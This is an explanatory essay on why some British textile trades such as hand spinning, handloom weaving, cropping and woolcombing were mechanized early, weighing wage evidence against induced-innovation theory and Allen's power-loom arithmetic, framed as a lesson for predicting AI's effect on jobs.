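# Why some high-wage skilled trades were automated early, and what that predicts for AI

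## Which trades were mechanized first, and what they paid

Between roughly 1760 and 1850, during the Industrial Revolution, British employers mechanized one textile trade after another, replacing hand workers with machines. A great many people lost their livelihoods, and economists now return to this period when they argue about which jobs artificial intelligence (AI) will take.

The popular view that machines replaced expensive workers first, because that saved the most money, fits only some trades. Croppers, who sheared the surface of woollen cloth, earned very good money around 1810 and could hardly find work ten or fifteen years later. Cotton weavers had about two prosperous decades before the power loom replaced them. But the largest group to lose its work, and one of the earliest, was the hand spinners, mostly women and children earning a few pence a day. Bricklayers and masons, who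 were among the best-paid manual workers, were still building by hand in 1850. Any explanation has to account for all of these workers, which requires comparing pay and dates of mechanization across trades, and both are hard to establish.

### The hand trades

Wages below are in shillings (s) and pence (d), with twelve pence to the shilling and twenty shillings to the pound.

Before the 1770s, people spun yarn at home on a wheel, drawing out fibres of wool, flax or cotton and twisting them together. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8% of the British population. Merchants paid spinners by the pound of yarn, so weekly earnings depended on speed as well as on the rate. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, therefore reconstructed earnings from account books and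 workhouse records. They put a wool spinner's output at 2.5 pounds of yarn a week and find that most rates were between 3d and 8d a pound, so even at 8d a spinner earned only 20d, or 1s 8d, a week. The great majority of spinners in their records earned 3d to 4d a day, or 1s 6d to 2s for a six-day week. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that spinners' pay was high by the eighteenth century, and the disagreement is unresolved.

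The piece rate is also the employer's unit labour cost, the wages paid per piece of output. Employers compare this with the cost of a machine, and it can be high even where weekly wages are low, if the work is slow enough.

Weaving crosses lengthwise threads (the warp) with a thread (the weft) that a shuttle carries from side to side. According to Allen, a good handloom weaver threw the shuttle about 100 times a minute but lost around a third of the working day to setting up and mending broken threads. A manufacturer delivered the yarn to the weaver's cottage, collected the cloth and paid by the piece, an arrangement known as putting out. In the Yorkshire town of Keighley, adults wove while children did the smaller jobs, and one firm let earnings build up and paid perhaps once every three months (Johnstone 1976, *The Standard of Living of Worsted Workers in Keighley*).

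Woolcombers prepared wool for worsted, a cloth made from long fibres that must lie straight before spinning. Ordinary woollen cloth uses short fibres that mat together. Woolcombers too worked mostly at home or in small groups. A January 1850 supplement to the *Morning Chronicle*, reproduced in Schools History's *Sanitary report of 1842*, describes them working alone or together in groups of three to five.

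Croppers worked at the other end of the process, raising the nap of woollen cloth with teazles (prickly plant heads) and then cutting it level with hand shears. According to Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers*, the shears were four feet long and weighed 40 pounds, and a fine piece of cloth needed three cuts. A slip could spoil cloth that several other trades had already worked on, so the merchant depended heavily on the cropper's skill.

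Calico printers stamped patterns onto cotton cloth with engraved blocks measuring ten inches by five. The economic historian William Cunningham, in *The Industrial Revolution*, reckons that one colour on a 28-yard piece took 448 applications of the block, each lined up with the last. A second colour required the same work again. Even with a plain pattern, six pieces could fill a printer's day, according to *Calico print workers* (Wilkes, 2014).

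The comparison also includes three later trades. Mule spinners were skilled men who ran large factory spinning machines called mules, so mechanization had created their craft. Hand compositors set type for printers letter by letter. Glass-bottle blowers shaped each bottle by blowing into molten glass.

### Three dates for every machine

The date a trade "was automated" can mean when a workable machine first existed (invention), when employers installed it (adoption), or when the hand workers lost the work (displacement). These events can be decades apart.

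In wool combing, decades passed between the first machines and the collapse of the hand trade. Edmund Cartwright, who also patented an early power loom, perfected a combing machine between 1790 and 1792. By 1794 a machine was running at Tiverton in Devon, where, as Cunningham reports, one overseer and eleven children did in an hour what would have taken a good workman thirty. Output per person was two and a half times the workman's, so much of the saving must have come from hiring children. More than half a century later, the *Morning Chronicle*'s correspondent heard "on good authority" that Bradford alone still had about 15,000 woolcombers. At Clough's, a Keighley firm whose wage books Johnstone studied, the average comber on the books earned about 15s a week in 1850 but only 2s 6d in 1857. Those who still had work in 1857 made nearly 12s, so most of the fall came from lost work and a smaller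 part from lower pay.

In cloth finishing, even more time passed between the first workable machine for part of the job and the collapse of the trade. According to a history of the medieval wool trade on the website Brewminate, which is a weak source, the gig mill, a machine for raising the nap, was in use in Wiltshire in the mid-fifteenth century. In 1812 crowds in Yorkshire were still attacking buildings that housed gig mills and shearing frames, the newer machines that did the cropping. If the Wiltshire date is roughly right, the interval was more than three hundred years.

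Trades also commonly adopted machines without displacing workers. In 1791, spinning jennies (hand-driven machines that spun several threads at once) were running in the Devon towns of Barnstaple and Ottery St Mary. They had made local spinners uneasy but, as Cunningham notes, had no noticeable effect on the trade. At Pucklechurch, near Bristol, however, the machines were pushing out the weaker spinners, while merchants wanted finer thread from the rest. Finer thread takes longer to spin, and the spinners were on piece rates, so they did more work for the same money, an early harm from mechanization that a count of lost jobs would miss.

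Displacement could also stall partway. At Brigg's, another Keighley worsted firm, power looms arrived in January 1837, and the hand weavers' share of output fell from 100% in April 1836 to 13% in July 1839. It then stayed between about an eighth and a quarter for seven years. Johnstone attributes this to the firm running its power looms whenever it could and using the remaining hand weavers to absorb fluctuations in trade. The firm dismissed its last hand weavers in the autumn of 1846.

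### The trades compared

The table lists trades in the order in which each got its first workable machine. A dash marks a missing figure. Few of the pay figures can be matched with a labourer's wage from the same town and year, so the comparisons are rough. The usual benchmark for a poor man's pay is the wage of a farm labourer in southern England, who could expect at most 8s a week in 1795, according to *The Labouring Classes in Early Industrial England, 1750-1850* (Rule, 1986). The entry for mule spinners draws on *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023), a study of strikes and patents.

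| Trade | Weekly pay, against a labourer's | First workable machine | Most hand work gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinners | 1s 6d to 2s (Humphries and Schneider); farm labourer at most 8s in 1795 (Rule) | By the 1770s (Allen) | By the 1830s, cotton before wool and flax (Schneider) |
| Calico block printers | — | Patent 1783 (Wilkes); in use about 1785 (Cunningham) | — |
| Woolcombers | — in the 1790s; about 15s in 1850 (Johnstone); labourer — | 1790–92 (Cunningham) | 1850s (Johnstone) |
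| Croppers | "Great wages" about 1814, no sum given (Spartacus Educational); labourer — | Shearing frame, by the early 1800s (Spartacus Educational) | 1820s (Spartacus Educational) |
| Handloom weavers (cotton) | About 5s more than a building labourer, average of 1800–14 (worked out from Allen) | 1803 (Allen) | 1840s (Allen) |
| Mule spinners | — | Self-acting mule, patent 1825 (Aurich and Dittmar) | — |
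| Hand compositors | — | Late nineteenth century | — |
| Glass-bottle blowers | — | Around 1900 | — |
| *For comparison:* masons, bricklayers, joiners | Perhaps 30s for skilled craftsmen in general, early 1800s (Rule); farm labourer at most 8s in 1795 | None of consequence by 1850 | Not by 1850 |

Allen also writes that weavers earned two or three times a labourer's wage in their best period, but his cost model implies a smaller premium on average. He calculates that if weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage between 1800 and 1814, a standard piece of cloth would have sold for 249d instead of 279d. A good weaver made just over two such pieces a week, so the premium was roughly 5s a week. A building labourer earned well over 5s a week, so weavers averaged less than double his pay, and the higher figures can only describe their best years.

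The evidence on calico printers is better for dates than for wages. Cunningham reports that the cylinder machine, which rolled the pattern onto the cloth, cut the labour needed to a hundredth, and that boys took over men's work. One Lancashire shop had 55 apprentices and two journeymen (trained men working for wages). He describes the printers' condition during the long wars with France, which ended in 1815, as "pitiable", with hardly any demand for skilled men. This dates their distress, but not the closure of the last big block-printing shops.

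The list includes the building trades because mechanized trades alone could not show whether high wages led to mechanization. If every trade on the list had been mechanized and well paid, high wages would look like a cause even if masons earned just as much and their work was never mechanized. Rule's figure of 30s is for craftsmen in general, so a particular mason may have earned more or less. He points out that builders put up the new factories and their workers' houses by one of the oldest methods, laying one brick on another. Trades without machines were not always well paid. Garment-making stayed a hand trade for another generation after power looms took over weaving, and Rule describes its workers as "sweated", meaning that they worked long hours for very little.

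Ordered by date of invention, the trades in the table give at most modest support to the idea that high-wage trades were mechanized early. Spinning was mechanized first, and spinners were poor. Weavers were doing well when the power loom became usable in 1803. The evidence on printers' and woolcombers' pay is only indirect. For example, Parliament heard the accusation in the 1790s that woolcombers would not work more than half their time, which, if true, suggests that they could live on half a week's pay.

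The support is weaker still when we look at what each trade paid at the time it was displaced. The combers who lost their work in the 1850s had been earning about 15s. Men in the Huddersfield woollen trade averaged roughly the same at the time, according to the newspaper reports collected in *Letters on the Cloth Districts of Yorkshire 1849-50* (2017). The hand weavers at Brigg's were down to about 5s a week by 1845. Both trades had lost any wage premium they once had before they lost the work. Of the trades in the table, only the croppers seem to have gone more or less straight from high pay to no work, and the only evidence of their pay is a single admiring phrase.

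### Why some hand workers earned more

A weekly wage of 25s can mean quite different things to an employer, depending on what holds it up.

Some trades paid well because they took years to learn. Calico printers spent seven years as apprentices, earning much less than journeymen, so part of a printer's later pay made up for those years. This extra pay lasts as long as the work needs the skill, because somebody has to bear the cost of teaching it. A machine that removes the need for training tempts employers because it lets them hire boys or other cheap labour permanently. Historians call this deskilling. The 55 apprentices in the Lancashire print shop were apprentices mostly in name, and few can have expected to become journeymen.

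The handloom weavers' high pay had a different source, a temporary shortage of labour. Machine spinning made yarn cheap from the 1780s, which sharply raised demand for weavers, and for a time there weren't enough of them. Economists call the resulting premium a rent, meaning pay above what the same person could get in the next best job. Allen finds that weavers and building labourers earned similar amounts in 1768, which suggests that weaving carried no lasting premium for skill. A shortage like this draws in newcomers. The number of weavers reached nearly a quarter of a million around 1810–20, and Rule describes a trade soon overstocked with labour. An employer facing a temporary shortage has a reason to want a machine now, but he can also wait for wages to fall, and he may regret buying the machine if they do. Cunningham thinks that weavers' pay eventually fell so low that it slowed the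 adoption of the power loom.

Some workers kept their pay up by controlling who could enter the trade and how it ran. In a pamphlet quoted in *Printers' Progress* (1986), a Manchester master complained that his journeymen calico printers limited the number of men he could employ, drove out overlookers they disliked, restricted the cylinder machine and even dictated which patterns it printed. He had every reason to exaggerate, but little of his complaint is about the wage bill. An employer in his position might want a machine that saved him nothing at current wages, either to gain control of his own works or to use as a threat in the next dispute. The self-acting mule is the standard example. Aurich and Dittmar see no rise in mule spinners' wages before its invention, and mill owners facing a strike hired the engineer Richard Roberts to build it. Workers with this kind of control can also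 restrict a machine's use once it exists, as the Manchester master's complaint about his cylinder machine suggests.

These reasons overlapped. Calico printers had both the long apprenticeship and the organization, and the records don't show how much of their pay came from each. The contemporary testimony about croppers is less reliable. George Walker, who drew them at work in 1814, blamed the invention of both the gig mill and the shearing frame on croppers who let their employers down "in times of urgent business". Employers' desire for control may explain the shearing frame, but it can hardly explain the gig mill if that machine was centuries old. Masons and other workshop craftsmen had much the same advantages as the printers. Rule credits such trades with long traditions, exclusivity and real skill. Their employers had the same motives for wanting a machine, but no such machine was available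 in 1850.

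## Why a high wage can bring a machine forward

People who expect employers to mechanize well-paid trades first usually rely on an argument from the British economist John Hicks. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, people start inventing ways to use less of it. He called such a price change "itself a spur to invention" (quoted in Rosenberg 1969, *The Direction of Technological Change*). Hicks thought so many European inventions saved labour because capital had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, making labour relatively expensive. Economists call this theory induced innovation, and it holds that the relative prices of labour, capital and materials steer which machines people invent and use.

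H. J. Habakkuk applied the idea to the United States in *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962). Land was plentiful there and farming paid well, so manufacturers had to offer high wages to attract workers. Habakkuk believed this gave them a stronger reason than British manufacturers had to replace workers with machines. Some nineteenth-century observers had thought the same. Joseph Whitworth, the leading machine-tool maker of the time, toured American workshops in 1853 and attributed their heavy use of machinery to scarce and costly labour (James and Skinner, *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox*, 1984).

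The theory covers both adoption and invention, and the arithmetic differs between them.

### When it pays to install a machine

Suppose a machine does the work of L workers, who each earn w a week. It costs M a week in interest, wear, repairs and power, and it needs m operators, who each earn v. The employer gains by installing it if

L·w > M + m·v

An employer gains from a machine when the wages it saves exceed the cost of running it. Suppose a machine replaces four workers, costs 60s a week and needs one operator at 8s a week. The total is 68s, so the break-even wage is 68s divided by four, or 17s. An employer whose workers earn 20s each saves 80s in wages and gains 12s a week. If they earn 15s each, he saves only 60s and loses 8s a week, so he is right not to use the machine.

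The break-even wage also depends on how many workers the machine replaces and who operates it. If an improved version replaces five workers for the same 68s, the break-even wage falls to about 13s 7d, and the employer paying 15s should now buy it. If the machine needed a trained man at the full craft wage instead of a boy at 8s, the break-even wage would rise from 17s to 20s. Deskilling therefore makes a machine worth buying for more employers, as it probably did at Tiverton, where children worked the combing machine.

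Low wages can delay the adoption of a machine without preventing it, as happened with cotton spinning in France. The Roots of Progress' *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?*, a review of Allen's 2009 book on the Industrial Revolution, gives his estimates for spinning mills like Richard Arkwright's. Such a mill returned 40% a year in Britain but only 9% in France, where capital invested in business could earn 15%. The French return later rose to 34% because the machines became more productive, even though they did not get cheaper and French wages did not rise. After 1815, France and Belgium switched to machine spinning.

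A general rise in wages may do much less than the rule seems to imply, because workers also make the machines. If wages, interest and materials all went up by a quarter, both sides of the inequality would grow equally and no employer would change his mind. The decision depends on the wage relative to the cost of capital. This was a problem for Habakkuk's account because, as the economic historian Peter Temin pointed out in 1966, American interest rates were higher than British ones. Suppose that interest makes up 20s of the machine's 60s, and that American manufacturers pay 50% more interest. The break-even wage rises to 19s 6d, and an employer paying 20s hardly gains from the machine.

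James and Skinner defend a narrower version of Habakkuk's claim. British visitors had admired the machinery in only a few American industries, among them guns, clocks, nails, furniture and farm implements, which together produced 7% of manufacturing output in 1849. Workers in these industries earned an average of $329 a year, against $237 in the rest of manufacturing. James and Skinner chose the industries for their reputation for machinery, not for their pay, so the wage gap is evidence of a link between the two. They explain it by arguing that machines substituted well for skilled labour and used a lot of natural resources, which were cheap in America. However, they had to simulate capital per worker in the matching British industries because they had no direct figures.

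Later price comparisons give this explanation mixed support. Allen (2013), in *American Exceptionalism as a Problem in Global History*, finds that American softwood cost about half the British price for most of the nineteenth century, which fits the furniture makers. But American iron often cost two or three times as much as British iron, which counts against the explanation for nails and hardware. He also compares a male labourer's wage with the cost of capital, counting interest, depreciation and the price of building materials. The ratio was about the same in both countries throughout the century, so American employers had no more reason than British ones to replace labourers. Allen thinks the market for craftsmen worked in much the same way, but says this needs more research.

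### High wages and cheap work

An employer's labor cost for each piece of cloth depends on the weaver's output as well as the wage. Suppose a weaver in one town earns 20s a week and finishes ten pieces, while a weaver in another earns 12s and finishes five. The first costs the employer 2s a piece and the second nearly 2s 5d, so the higher-paid weaver is cheaper per piece.

Differences in output per weaver can reverse the prediction about machines. A machine that makes forty pieces a week replaces four weavers in the high-wage town, who earn 80s between them, or eight in the low-wage town, who earn 96s. If it costs 68s a week to run in either place, it saves 12s a week in the high-wage town and 28s in the low-wage one. Comparing weekly wages would therefore give the wrong prediction, so places making the same thing should be compared by unit labour cost.

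In *Precocious Albion*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda dispute Allen's view that high British wages led to the inventions of the Industrial Revolution. They think British workers earned more than French workers largely because they got more done. The agricultural writer Arthur Young wrote in 1790 that "labour is generally in reality the cheapest where it is nominally the dearest", and Thomas Malthus gave a similar opinion in 1824. Better food is one likely reason British workers were more productive, and England also had a national system of poor relief that prevented the worst malnutrition. On this view, better health and training raised workers' wages and also made them better at adapting new machines and keeping them running. Young and Malthus offered only impressions, though, and the dispute depends on how much workers in the two countries produced.

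Unit labour cost is less useful for comparing two trades, because a pound of yarn and a cropped cloth are different products. That comparison depends on the total pay of the workers one machine replaces. A machine for a poorly paid trade therefore has to be either very fast or very cheap. Hand spinners usually earned at most 2s a week, so the machine in the example would have to replace more than 34 of them to be worth installing.

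### When it pays to invent one

Allen writes that English wages and fuel prices made machines profitable to use "and, therefore, to invent". The second does not follow automatically from the first. Somebody has to pay for the failed prototypes, and can recover the money only if enough employers buy the finished machine. An invention is worth attempting if

development cost < weekly saving per machine × number of machines × weeks in use

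This is the most that an inventor could hope for. In practice employers keep part of the saving, and rivals copy the design.

Two hypothetical trades could use the machine from the earlier example. In the first, 1,000 workers earn 20s a week, so there is room for 250 machines that each save 12s, or £150 a week in total. In the second, 20,000 workers earn 18s. Each machine saves only 4s, but there is room for 5,000 of them, so the total saving is £1,000 a week. Mechanizing the second trade is worth much more, although its workers earn less. If they earned 15s, it would be worth nothing, however many workers there were, until someone invented a faster or cheaper machine. Hand spinning was very poorly paid, but it was an enormous market for anyone who could invent a machine that saved money at such low wages.

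High wages raise the saving from each machine, but they can also reduce the number of customers an inventor has. Acemoglu (2010) notes in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* that scarce, expensive labour leaves fewer workers to use a new technology and reduces the profits of firms that might buy it.

### Why save labour in particular?

The best-known objection to Hicks is that employers want to cut costs of any kind. Rosenberg quotes the economist W. E. G. Salter, who argued in 1960 that when wages rise, an employer welcomes any saving, in labour or capital, and has no reason to concentrate on labour. Other theorists went further, arguing that in a perfectly competitive market employers pay for each input exactly what its last unit adds to the value of output, so labour is never a worse bargain than coal or machinery, whatever the wage.

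A higher wage makes designs that save labour more valuable relative to designs that save coal, even though a pound saved on either is worth the same. If the wage rises from 12s to 20s a week, a design that frees one worker saves 8s a week more, while the value of a design that saves a ton of coal stays the same. An inventor who finds the two equally difficult should now work on the first. If saving labour is far harder, the higher wage may not change the inventor's choice. Wages can therefore influence what inventors choose to work on, but only among designs that are technically feasible.

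Rosenberg accepts more of Salter's argument. Employers always want lower costs, he argues, so that can't explain why a particular invention came when it did. He looks instead for events that forced people's attention onto one problem, often a bottleneck. John Kay's flying shuttle sped up weaving until spinners could not keep up. Inventors then mechanized spinning, which produced more yarn than the weavers could handle, and the power loom followed. Strikes and the loss of a supply could have the same effect. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates during the First World War, German chemists perfected a way of fixing nitrogen from the air.

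Rosenberg also concludes that the size of an invention need bear no relation to the size of the problem that prompted it. In 1900 the engineer Frederick W. Taylor and his colleagues showed a new tool steel that could cut metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, where the previous limit for heavy cuts had been about 20. Existing lathes could not take the strain, so manufacturers rebuilt them with heavier frames and stronger drives. In the process they also developed gearboxes that let the operator change speed by moving a lever, which was more than the new steel required.

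He also admits that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. Nearly all of his are bottlenecks that somebody solved, and unsolved ones would be much harder to collect. The cotton example does not clearly separate his theory from Hicks's either. When weavers were scarce, manufacturers had both yarn piling up and a rising wage bill, and either could have led them to look for a loom. The two theories differ when wages hold steady but production keeps getting held up, because only Rosenberg's gives a reason to expect employers to look for a machine.

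The economist Paul David offered another answer in 1975, which Kelly and colleagues summarize. In his account, employers in a high-wage country choose the more mechanized of the methods already available, and nobody has to aim at saving labour. People then improve whatever method they are using, and they improve machines faster than hand methods. The high-wage country pulls ahead, and eventually the machines are so good that low-wage countries adopt them too, as France did with the spinning mill. The early lead grows only because machines have more room for improvement than hand methods. Habakkuk had assumed something similar, according to *Factor Substitution and Labor Productivity Growth in American Manufacturing, 1839–1899*, which says the labour-scarcity hypothesis included the belief that technical possibilities "were richest at the capital intensive end of the spectrum".

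### When scarce labour discourages invention

This section has so far considered only machines that replace workers. Acemoglu considers other kinds of technology too, and finds that scarce labour can either encourage or discourage innovation. The effect depends on how the technology changes labour's marginal product, which is the extra output from one more worker.

Scarce labour encourages the invention of self-acting machines and discourages the invention of better hand tools. A self-acting machine does work that an additional worker would otherwise have done, so it lowers the marginal product of labour and is most valuable where workers are hard to find. A better hand tool usually raises the marginal product of labour, because each worker who has one produces more. But each tool needs a worker to use it, so its inventor has fewer customers where workers are scarce.

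Let G(L, θ) be output with L workers and technology of level θ, and let C(θ) be the cost of developing that technology. Developers raise θ until a little more would add as much to cost as to output. A smaller workforce makes better technology more rewarding, and so raises the level they choose, if ∂²G/∂L∂θ, the effect of better technology on labour's marginal product, is negative. If it is positive, the reverse happens.

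One of Acemoglu's examples illustrates the first case numerically. With land and capital fixed at one unit each, output is G = 3[θ + (1 − θ)L^(1/3)], where a higher θ shifts work from people to capital, and development costs 3θ²/2. The marginal gain from raising θ, 3(1 − L^(1/3)), equals the marginal cost, 3θ, when θ = 1 − L^(1/3). With a labour supply of 1/64, θ is 3/4 and the wage is 4. If the government imposes a minimum wage of 5, employers cut employment to 1/125 and θ rises to 4/5. The higher wage has brought technology forward, as Hicks would predict, and nearly half the workers have lost their jobs. Total output may rise or fall, depending on the other assumptions.

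Many standard models of economic growth assume that better technology always makes an additional worker more valuable, so in those models scarce labour slows progress. The opposite result arises more naturally in models where machines take over one task after another and an employer mechanizes a task once the machine costs less than the labour. Acemoglu thinks that British and American inventions of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries may well have been of this second, labour-replacing kind, but he considers the question open and thinks the answer probably varies by period and industry. The same rise in wages could speed the arrival of a machine in one trade while delaying a better tool in another.

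### What would count against the theory

The theory of induced innovation is too easy to defend after the event. People can credit the high wage if a well-paid trade was mechanized, and say the machine was too difficult to build if it wasn't. Masons, for example, would fit the theory either way. Part of the problem is that cost and technical feasibility are hard to separate. *Mechanization in Industry* argues that engineers could build an adequate machine for almost any operation if expense didn't matter, so a machine that seems impossible may just be extremely expensive to develop. A fair test has to examine a result that could have contradicted the theory.

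Timing is one test of the theory. If expensive labour prompted a machine, then wages, or better still unit labour costs, should have been high or rising before inventors began work. Humphries and Schneider find that neither spinners' wages nor their piece rates moved in a way that could explain the spinning jenny. Allen rejects their evidence, but if they are right, the theory fails for spinning, the largest trade of all. Even a well-timed rise in wages would not prove the theory, since something else, such as booming demand for cloth, might have caused both the rise and the invention. Sudden labour shortages unrelated to the trade's own fortunes are a better test.

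Employers should also have adopted machines first where labour was expensive relative to the machine. Arthur Young reported in 1807 that Witney in Oxfordshire had low wages and no coal nearby, yet manufacturers there were using jennies and flying shuttles. Kelly and colleagues cite this as evidence against Allen. A single town proves little, because a cheap enough machine can save money even where wages are low. It would be a serious problem for Allen's argument if many towns like Witney had mechanized as early as their high-wage neighbours.

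If high wages drove invention, Britain should also have produced mostly labour-saving inventions. Kelly and colleagues point out that it also produced the marine chronometer, chlorine bleaching and gas lighting, which are hard to see as attempts to save labour. Steam engines that replaced waterwheels or horses substituted one kind of capital for another. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann saw little sign that British technology as a whole saved labour before 1830, apart from a short period during the Napoleonic Wars. This counts against high wages as an explanation of the whole Industrial Revolution. It is much weaker evidence about croppers or handloom weavers, because machines clearly did replace them, and the question in their case is whether their wages were part of the reason.

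## The handloom weavers and the power loom

In his study of the handloom weavers, Allen argues that their high pay during the shortage made a slow power loom worth using years before it would otherwise have saved money. The loom then helped to ruin the weavers. Allen gives the prices, costs and machine speeds behind his claim, so readers can follow the arithmetic and see which assumptions it depends on.

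### A shortage of weavers

William Radcliffe, a weaver's son who became a cotton manufacturer, described the boom in a memoir of 1828, excerpted in *William Radcliffe on the effects of technological change in the cotton industry* (2017). In 1770, he recalled, a father earned between 8s and 10s 6d a week at his loom, and it took six to eight people to prepare and spin the yarn for one weaver. By 1788 nearly every household in his township had put its spinning wheel into storage, because jennies now made the yarn, but the number of looms had hardly changed. Then better machine yarn arrived, demand for cloth rose sharply, and people turned barns and cart-houses into weaving shops. Families were soon bringing home 40s to 120s a week.

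Radcliffe was recalling events from up to sixty years earlier, and his sums are what whole families earned, so they are weak evidence of one man's earnings. But employment figures support his account of the trade's growth. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) puts the number of cotton handloom weavers at 108,000 in 1788 and 184,000 in 1806.

The date when weavers' pay took off is less clear, and it matters to whether high pay prompted anyone to invent a loom. Radcliffe dated the trade's "golden age" from 1788 to 1803. Contemporary estimates of weekly pay, which Allen also uses, rise quickly between 1770 and 1790. But when Allen calculates weavers' incomes from the prices of cloth and yarn, the boom comes later. On that calculation, weavers of coarse cloth did well around 1780, fell back to roughly a labourer's pay by the late 1780s, and pulled ahead again only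 in the late 1790s, this time for about twenty years.

### From Cartwright to Horrocks

In 1784 Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, met some cotton spinners at Matlock in Derbyshire who argued, according to Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, that machines now produced so much yarn that it would soon be impossible to find people to weave it. Cartwright suggested a weaving machine, and they scoffed. He knew nothing about textiles and had never built a machine, but he hired a carpenter and a smith to help him make a loom. It was so cumbersome that two strong men could keep it going only slowly. After patenting it, he went to watch a weaver at work.

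Cartwright's later designs were better but never made money. He built a mill with 20 looms, powered at first by a bull and later by a steam engine. In 1790 other manufacturers built Manchester's first power-loom shed, a 400-loom mill under his patent, and it burnt down. The economist Sydney Chapman, in *Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904), thinks the fire was probably no great loss to the owners, who were experimenting at great cost with little success. Cartwright spent about £30,000 on the power loom in all. Parliament gave him £10,000 in 1809.

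William Horrocks of Stockport started work on power looms in 1795, had about 50 running by 1800, and patented an improved design in 1803. Allen considers this design the first to succeed commercially. It depended on the dressing machine, invented the same year. Weavers had to coat, or dress, the warp threads with flour paste to keep them from fraying. On the early power looms, an attendant had to stop the loom to dress each short length of warp as it unrolled, so every loom needed its own worker. Thomas Johnson, a weaver employed by Radcliffe, invented a machine that dressed the whole warp beforehand, so one weaver with an assistant could run two looms.

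### How fast a loom had to be

Allen measures looms by their average picks per minute over the working day, where a pick is one pass of the shuttle across the warp. A good hand weaver averaged 65, allowing for time lost to setting up and mending threads. Horrocks's power loom of 1803 averaged 35. It could still compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, while Allen assumes that a weaver at home worked nine and a half. Its operators were also mostly women, who earned less than hand weavers, and each minded two looms.

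Allen bases his calculation on printer's cloth, a standard plain cotton sold in pieces 29 yards long. With 84 weft threads to the inch, a piece takes 87,696 picks, or about 22 and a half hours at 65 picks a minute. A weaver working 47.5 hours a week therefore finished 2.1 pieces, or about 61 yards. (Allen's text gives 61 yards as a day's output, but his annual total of 3,062 yards shows that he means a week's.) The weaver's income follows from the price of the cloth:

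weekly income = (price of a piece − yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces per week

Between 1800 and 1814 a piece of cloth sold for 279d on average. Yarn cost about 189d of that, which left 90d for the weaver, the manufacturer and everything else. Allen puts the price at 249d if weavers had earned a labourer's wage, which would have left only 60d. An 11% fall in the price of cloth would therefore have removed a third of the money remaining after yarn. A power-loom mill sold the same cloth and bought the same yarn, so lower pay for hand weavers would have cut its margin by the same 30d, even though it employed none of them.

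To find out whether a mill was worth building, Allen solves this equation for r, the annual rate of return:

K = Σ (pq − costs) / (1 + r)^t, summed over t = 1 to 10 years

K is the cost of building and equipping the mill, p is the price of a piece, and q is the number of pieces the mill makes in a year. The annual running costs include yarn, coal, flour and wages. A mill with 100 looms, dressing machines and a ten-horsepower steam engine cost about £4,531. To earn 15% on that over ten years, it had to clear roughly £900 a year after running costs.

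Allen finds that a mill with dressing machines earned 10% if its looms averaged 36 picks a minute, and 15% at 38. Investors at the time expected a return in that range. At 30 picks the return was −11%, and at 25 the mill could not cover its running costs. Horrocks's loom came into commercial use at 35 picks, and Allen takes the near match as evidence that his model is sound.

He then repeats the calculation with cloth at 249d. Running at 38 picks a minute, twelve hours a day, six days a week, 100 looms make about 9,400 pieces a year. Losing 30d on each costs the owner about £1,170, which is more than the whole £900. Faster looms can make up the difference, because the mill paid a power-loom weaver the same weekly wage however much cloth her looms produced, but the looms now have to reach about 64 picks a minute.

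| Break-even speed, picks a minute | Weavers' actual pay (cloth at 279d) | Labourer's pay (cloth at 249d) |
|---|---|---|
| With dressing machines | 38 | About 64 |
| Without dressing machines | Well above 39 | About 80 |

High pay alone was not enough to make Horrocks's loom profitable. Without dressing machines, even a slightly faster loom running at 39 picks would have returned −32%. Allen dates the first looms to reach 64 picks to 1822, which suggests that the golden age brought the power loom into use almost twenty years early. The gap may be somewhat shorter, because he also writes that improved versions of Horrocks's loom reached about 65 picks in the first two decades of the century. These figures come from Allen's 2016 working paper, and the version published in 2018 makes the same argument.

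### Pay collapsed before the power loom took over

Weavers' pay fell steeply after 1806, especially after the war with France ended in 1815. The table combines the pay and employment figures from Acemoglu and Johnson with the power loom counts from Chapman's book.

| Year | Handloom weaver's average weekly pay | Cotton handloom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240d (20s) | 184,000 | Few |
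| 1813 | — | 212,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 99d (8s 3d) | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1829–30 | 75d (6s 3d) | About 240,000 | 55,500 |
| 1833 | — | 200,000 to 250,000 | 100,000 |

Weavers were also working longer for their money. People later remembered a four-day week in the good years, but by the 1830s many weavers worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly earnings would buy, and averaged the four figures. The average fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

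There were too few power looms by 1820 to explain the collapse in hand weavers' wages, although MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a 2026 summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's article, states that the power loom spread between 1800 and 1820 and that wages collapsed "as a result". Richard Guest, an early historian of the cotton trade whom Cunningham quotes, reckoned that a boy or girl with two power looms could weave three and a half times as much as the best hand weaver. At that rate, the 14,150 power looms of 1820 did the work of about 25,000 very good hand weavers, equal to about 10% of the 240,000 weavers in the trade. In 1813 the share was about 2%. *The Industrial Revolution* dates serious distress among weavers to 1813 and concludes that machinery cannot have been the cause, since the power loom "was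 still in its infancy".

The overcrowding that Rule describes explains the early fall in pay better. Weaving plain cotton was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and people kept entering the trade after the high pay had gone. Weavers who set up as small masters made the fall worse. One witness told Parliament in 1834 that they had to sell their cloth every week to keep going, and Chapman adds that many would accept any price to avoid being left with stock. Peace probably hurt weavers too, since discharged soldiers and sailors needed work. The power loom became a major cause in the 1820s, when it held down the price of plain cloth and left weavers' pay little chance of recovering. Weavers in Oldham began to notice its effects in 1818 or 1820.

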